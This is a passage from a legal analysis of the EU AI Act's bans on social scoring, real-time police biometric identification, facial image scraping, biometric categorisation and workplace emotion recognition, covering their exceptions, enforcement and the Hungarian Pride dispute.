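Liability would depend on who added the data. The municipality is responsible for its own use of the system. A company that supplied only the first version could fairly say that it never provided the illegal one, but a company that sold a ready-made score based on consumer data could not. If the municipality replaced the system with a simple points formula written by its staff, the ban might not apply, because the AI Act covers only AI systems. Genicot points out that many scores do not use AI.

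### Credit scores and other scoring already in use

The same distinction between relevant and unrelated data determines how the ban applies to private companies. According to the European Commission, a credit agency violates the ban if it uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide whether somebody should get a housing loan, and a life insurer violates it if it uses unrelated spending data from a bank to set premiums. Credit scoring remains lawful if it relies on income, expenses and other relevant financial circumstances, and complies with consumer protection law. A car insurer may also charge a driver more for speeding recorded by a device in the car, if the increase is proportionate to the risk.

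Recital 31 protects lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, and the Commission relies heavily on other laws to determine which evaluations are lawful. This works fairly well for consumer credit, because the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 specifies which kinds of financial information lenders may use and forbids them to obtain information from social networks. The Commission cites no comparable EU rules on data for detecting benefit fraud, so the earlier question of whether data come from an unrelated context is harder to answer for a welfare office than for a bank.

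Genicot argues that the ban could matter in Europe even if nobody there plans to build a Chinese-style system, because a score becomes "social" through its use, whatever its designers intended. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, landlords, employers and car insurers have consulted credit scores that agencies originally produced for lenders. If this happened in an EU country, he argues, the ban could apply to a landlord's use of a score even though a bank may lawfully use the same one. Scores with a single purpose could also be illegal if they led to disproportionate treatment, for example if a bank refused somebody a loan because they were connected to bad borrowers.

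Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale compare the ban on social scoring with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions but, unlike the ban, has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

The Guidelines support Genicot to some extent, since several of their examples resemble systems that European authorities have used. Besides the Dutch case, the Commission mentions a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, which Poland abandoned after it was found unconstitutional. But this support is not wholly independent, because Genicot sent a draft of his article to the Commission's AI Office in August 2024, and he notes that the Guidelines reproduce some of his statements. The Polish example also shows that other law could already stop a bad scoring system. Genicot leaves open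 whether courts will adopt his broad reading.

### Guidance and enforcement so far

The Dutch data protection authority asked for public comments on the ban on 18 December 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. It published a summary of the responses in 2025. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition* reports that respondents worried about bias and discrimination even in systems that the AI Act allows, and that they thought transparency alone could not guarantee limits on unfair outcomes. The summary records what respondents thought, so it gives companies little guidance on which scores are illegal.

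According to the Future of Privacy Forum, no authority had announced any enforcement action under the ban by March 2026. The Forum dates the enforcement rules from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gives 2 August 2026 in its May 2026 review of the prohibited practices. In May 2026, member states were still designating enforcement authorities. They had told the Commission that they lacked practical experience and concrete cases for judging the bans.

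Data protection law has produced results sooner. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies on it heavily. The Austrian and Hamburg data protection authorities applied that ruling in 2025, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. In September the Austrian authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for automated decisions without their consent. Under the GDPR, the complainant did not have to show that the data came from an unrelated context or that the treatment was disproportionate.

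## The ban on real-time biometric identification by police

A police force that connects street cameras to face recognition software can look for one wanted person among everybody who walks past. The software measures each face, compares it with a database of faces and alerts an officer when it finds a match. The draft AI Act banned the use of such systems for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces if they matched people in real time, meaning without significant delay. The ban also covered matching by other bodily features, such as voice or gait.

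The draft let member states allow live identification for three purposes:

- targeted searches for potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding, identifying or prosecuting people suspected of a crime that could lead to a European Arrest Warrant and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years.

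A judge or an independent administrative authority had to approve each "individual use" beforehand or, in an emergency, shortly afterwards.

The Law Enforcement Directive, the counterpart of the GDPR for police forces, already covered police face recognition. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that police had found it easier than companies to get such systems authorised, and that national courts had not read the directive as forbidding them altogether. The draft therefore tightened the law. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities went much further, calling for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". Parliament's position of June 2023 would have removed the exceptions for live identification, but the Council wanted to keep them.

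The European Commission's Guidelines give the clearest examples of why police might need the exceptions. A kidnapper is moving a child by car, or a man who has killed twelve people at a Christmas market may have boarded a train, and the police want to look for one face at several stations at once. Recital 33 of the adopted law, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that the public interest outweighs the risks in such narrowly defined situations. Recital 32 acknowledges most of the dangers that critics feared: live identification can make people feel constantly watched, discourage them from attending demonstrations, and produce biased errors that officers have little time to correct. The two sides disagreed more about whether rare emergencies justified these dangers than about the dangers themselves.

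### The exceptions in the final law

The adopted Article 5(1)(h) keeps the three exceptions but changes each of them.

| Purpose | 2021 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims and missing people | Potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people of any age |
| Preventing threats | Specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | The same for life and safety, but a terrorist threat need only be genuine and foreseeable |
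| Finding suspects | Crimes eligible for a European Arrest Warrant, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | Sixteen listed types of crime, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The third change, to the list of offences, matters most. The arrest warrant rules list 32 types of offence, including fraud and corruption. Annex II of the AI Act keeps about half of them, such as terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. The European Commission gives the example of police who have a composite picture of a burglar and run live face recognition in one neighbourhood for one weekend. This is illegal, even with those limits, because burglary is not on the list.

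The final Act is broader than the draft in some of its exceptions. Police can now use the technology to search for missing adults, but only if the search is for law enforcement purposes. The terrorism exception now covers "foreseeable" threats as well as imminent ones.

Article 5(2) adds that the police may use live identification only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". Read literally, this would require them to know whom they are looking for, but the European Commission reads it more loosely. In its view, if the police have concrete indications that a terrorist group will attack at a certain time and place, they may search for any member of the group, provided that they have a database of its members. They may not scan a festival crowd in the hope of catching wanted criminals. They also may not check football fans against a long watchlist unconnected with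 the match, even if the list includes some people for whom a live search would be lawful.

### What a judge must approve

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it unclear what counted as an "individual use". Intelligence agencies in some countries use thematic warrants, which cover a whole organisation, place or purpose. A judge might similarly authorise a search for all the missing children on a list, or for everybody subject to a European Arrest Warrant, as a single use.

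The final law requires authorisation for "each use", which hardly settles the question, but the limits on what a judge may approve matter more. The use must remain within what is strictly necessary in time, area and the people it concerns, and the European Commission says the area should not normally be an entire city or country. The law also requires reasons to believe that the person sought is involved in one of the permitted situations. A permanent search for everybody with an outstanding warrant would fail these tests. A single authorisation can probably still cover several members of a terrorist group or several railway stations, so the final law meets the objection only for the broadest warrants.

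The authorising body must be independent, and its decision must bind the police. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cited a judgment on access to communications data in which the Court of Justice held that a public prosecutor involved in an investigation is not neutral enough to approve surveillance. The European Commission relies on the same judgment and would apply it to investigative judges who supervise the police work in question. In an emergency, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the authorising body refuses, they must stop at once and delete the images and results.

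The law also requires the police to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy a system, and to register it in an EU database. The assessment has to consider passers-by as well as the suspect. Registration allows little public scrutiny, because police systems are listed in a non-public section of the database.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the draft did not explicitly require anybody to publish the number or type of authorisations judges issued. The final law largely meets this objection for numbers, but less clearly for types. The police must notify two national authorities of each use. These authorities' annual reports to the European Commission include the number and outcome of authorisation decisions, and the Commission publishes its own annual report based on aggregated data. Researchers should therefore be able to see whether judges ever refuse. They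 may not learn much about individual cases, since the reports must leave out sensitive operational data, which the Commission thinks could include the locations and cameras used.

### Cameras that are already in place

Police need cameras and software before they can carry out any real-time biometric identification that a judge approves. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that any authorisation therefore requires infrastructure that somebody can later use for other purposes. They linked this to the complaint that the draft legitimised mass surveillance.

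This objection still applies to the final law. The European Commission says that installing biometric-ready cameras is not prohibited. It gives the example of a city where police install such cameras near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with the LGBT+ community. The police would break the ban only if they then used the cameras for a prohibited search, such as the indiscriminate identification of passers-by. They do not need authorisation under the AI Act to install the system, although it must meet the requirements for high-risk systems once these apply.

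A defender of the law could reply that a ban on installation would be difficult to define, because ordinary cameras are already everywhere and a software update can enable many of them to recognize faces. But regulating use works only if somebody notices misuse. People walking past a camera cannot tell whether the matching is switched on, and the authorities depend heavily on the police to report their own searches.

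### Sales to foreign governments

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the biometric ban covered only use, so EU companies could sell systems to oppressive governments even if using them in the EU would be illegal. They cited two examples from an Amnesty International report. The French company Idemia, formerly Morpho, had sold face recognition to the Shanghai Public Security Bureau, and the Dutch company Noldus had sold its FaceReader software to China's Ministry of Public Security.

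The gap is real, but a ban on marketing would not have closed it. "Placing on the market" refers to the EU market, and "putting into service" to supply for use in the EU, so a French company that delivers a system to Shanghai does neither. The bans on manipulation and social scoring cover marketing, but for the same reason they do not cover exports. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius seem to have overlooked this, since they also wrote that the manipulation ban would prohibit sales to oppressive regimes.

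A marketing ban could have had an indirect effect, because a company that cannot sell at home has fewer customers to pay for its research. It would also have undermined the exceptions, because police cannot use live identification to find a kidnapped child if nobody is allowed to supply the system.

To stop exports, the law would have to cover sellers based in the EU even when they sell elsewhere. In June 2023, Parliament proposed extending the law to providers that placed systems "referred to in Article 5" on the market outside the EU, if the provider or distributor was located inside it. The adopted law has no such clause. The clause might not have stopped exports of live identification systems anyway, because Parliament's version of that ban still covered only their use, and companies could have argued that selling them was never prohibited.

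Exports therefore still fall under the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which controls trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledged that some sales of biometric systems may need authorisation under the regulation, and that civil society groups had criticised it for containing no outright prohibitions. The objection about exports is valid, but it applies to all of Article 5.

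### Searching recorded footage

The ban applies only to live matching. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that police could film a protest and identify the participants afterwards. The final law still allows this practice, called post remote biometric identification. In a nearly identical example from the European Commission, police compare street camera footage with photographs from social media and identify a man who organised a protest without notifying the authorities. The Commission says the AI Act does not prohibit this.

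"Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act" adds in a footnote that other law might restrict police use of biometric identification. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that using face recognition against a peaceful protester was disproportionate. The Law Enforcement Directive also allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

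Whether matching counts as live or later depends on the delay after recording. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person is likely to have left the place where the camera recorded them. Scanning visitors as they enter a concert hall is live identification, while searching the same video after the concert because of an incident during it counts as later identification. An officer who secretly photographs somebody with a phone and immediately checks the picture against a database may be breaking the ban, depending on the circumstances.

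The AI Act classifies post identification as high-risk and adds duties in Article 26(10). Police who want to search footage for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a judge, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not search in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These rules are weaker than those for live matching because they do not limit searches to a list of serious offences, and police do not need permission to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. This exemption probably covers much of what police want from the technology, since they often start with footage of somebody they do not know.

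Even these duties do not apply yet. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Police forces may have longer for systems already in service by then, because systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply unless their design changes significantly. The legislators justified the postponement by citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Missing standards are a good reason to postpone rules on accuracy or data quality, but police can ask a judge for permission without them.

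The amendment does not defer the bans already in force (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, police must therefore satisfy all the conditions in Article 5 when they match faces live, but have no specific duties under the AI Act if they do the matching later. The delay also affects live searches, because it postpones the requirement that two trained people confirm each match. Article 5 already forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a live match.

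### Shops, stadiums and online spaces

The draft ban did not cover uses outside law enforcement, such as crowd control or public health. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius listed this as a shortcoming, but noted that the GDPR normally requires high-quality consent from everyone scanned, unless a proportionate national law authorises the system. Such consent is effectively impossible to obtain from a crowd.

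The final law has the same limit. According to the European Commission, the ban does not cover a shopping centre that uses live face recognition on its own initiative to find shoplifters. It does apply if the police entrust the centre with the same task, and no exception is available because shoplifting is too minor an offence.

Data protection law has filled some of this gap. The Commission mentions a Dutch supermarket that was not allowed to use live face recognition against shoplifters, and a French court that rejected a trial at the entrances of two schools because badges would have been enough. French and Spanish authorities also opposed the use of face recognition at football grounds. The omission is therefore less serious than it looks, provided data protection authorities enforce the GDPR.

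The ban also does not cover online spaces, because the law defines a publicly accessible space as a physical place. Police may therefore run live identification on a video stream or in a chat room without meeting the conditions of Article 5. The definition also excludes prisons and border crossing points, but normally includes the street leading to the border.

### New bans on scraping, categorisation and emotion recognition

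Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also objected that the draft did not ban systems that sort people by their bodies without identifying them. The draft imposed only weak transparency duties on these systems, with exceptions for the police. Article 5(1)(g) of the final law bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban covers placing these systems on the EU market as well as using them.

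This only partly answers the complaint. The list does not include age, gender, disability or health. The European Commission regards a system meant to deduce race from voice as illegal, but not one that sorts people by skin colour, although sorting by skin colour could often serve the same purpose. The ban also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Police could read the quoted words as a general exemption for themselves. The Commission reads them more narrowly, as permission to sort lawfully obtained datasets, for example to find victims in images of child abuse.

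Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 justifies the ban on the grounds that the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and students are in a weak position to object. A call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The ban extends to job applicants, and the European Commission would not accept the detection of burnout as a medical reason. But the Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, which leaves out software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of emails.

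The ban on emotion recognition also does not cover police who scan a stadium for angry faces, because the spectators are neither at work nor at school. Noldus's FaceReader analyses expressions and does not identify anybody, so it was a poor example of what the ban on live identification covers. The emotion recognition ban is more relevant, but it would not normally stop a European police force from buying such software for use on the public.

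The third addition, Article 5(1)(e), bans AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. The European Commission gives the example of a company that collects pictures from social media, turns the faces into mathematical representations and lets customers upload a photograph to find a match. Collecting images of one suspect is still allowed, but a company cannot evade the ban by scraping one group after another until it has everybody. A database completed before February 2025 falls outside the ban if nobody expands it through untargeted scraping, though the GDPR still applies. Police can also compare faces with their own criminal records, so the ban limits how many people they can identify but does not prevent identification altogether.

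### National security

The draft expressly excluded only military systems. The adopted Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security, whoever operates them. An intelligence agency, or a private company working for it, therefore does not need a listed crime, an impact assessment or an authorisation under the AI Act to run live face recognition in a railway station. National law and human rights law still apply.

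The European Commission tries to keep this national security exclusion narrow. The AI Act still covers ordinary policing, including the protection of public security. If a security agency lends its system to the police, the Act applies to the police's use. A company that sells one product for both national security and policing must comply with the Act, although the agency's own use stays exempt. The Court of Justice has also held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by declaring that a measure protects national security.

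The line between policing and national security is least clear for terrorism. Preventing a terrorist attack is one of the three purposes for which police may use live identification, but the Court of Justice also treats it as a matter of national security. A government that finds Article 5 too demanding could avoid it by giving the task to its intelligence service. In this respect, the final law is weaker than the draft that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised.

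### National laws and the dispute over Hungary

Since 2 February 2025, police have needed a national law to use live identification for law enforcement in public spaces, even when one of the ban's exceptions applies. Each member state decides whether to pass such a law, and which of the three purposes and listed crimes it covers. This is the best answer to the charge that the ban legitimises surveillance, though the draft also left the choice to member states.

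National laws may be stricter than the AI Act but not more permissive. Governments must notify the European Commission of these laws within 30 days of adopting them, and the Commission has promised to publish them. The Commission warns that courts may refuse to enforce a law if the government failed to notify it. Ireland and Denmark have special positions under the EU treaties and may decide not to apply this ban in full.

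In March 2025, within weeks of the ban taking effect, Hungary's parliament prohibited assemblies that break the country's law against showing homosexuality to minors. The measure was aimed at Pride marches, and it let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other rights groups argued that this violated Article 5 and asked the Commission to act.

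Attending a prohibited march was a minor offence that led to a fine, so it could not come under the exception for suspects, which requires a listed crime with a possible sentence of four years. The legal dispute therefore depends mainly on whether the matching is live. On the Commission's reading, the ban should apply if officers send in photographs while the march is still under way, because the people in them have probably not left. If the police wait until the next day, the ban does not apply, and the marchers have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive and the *Glukhin* judgment.
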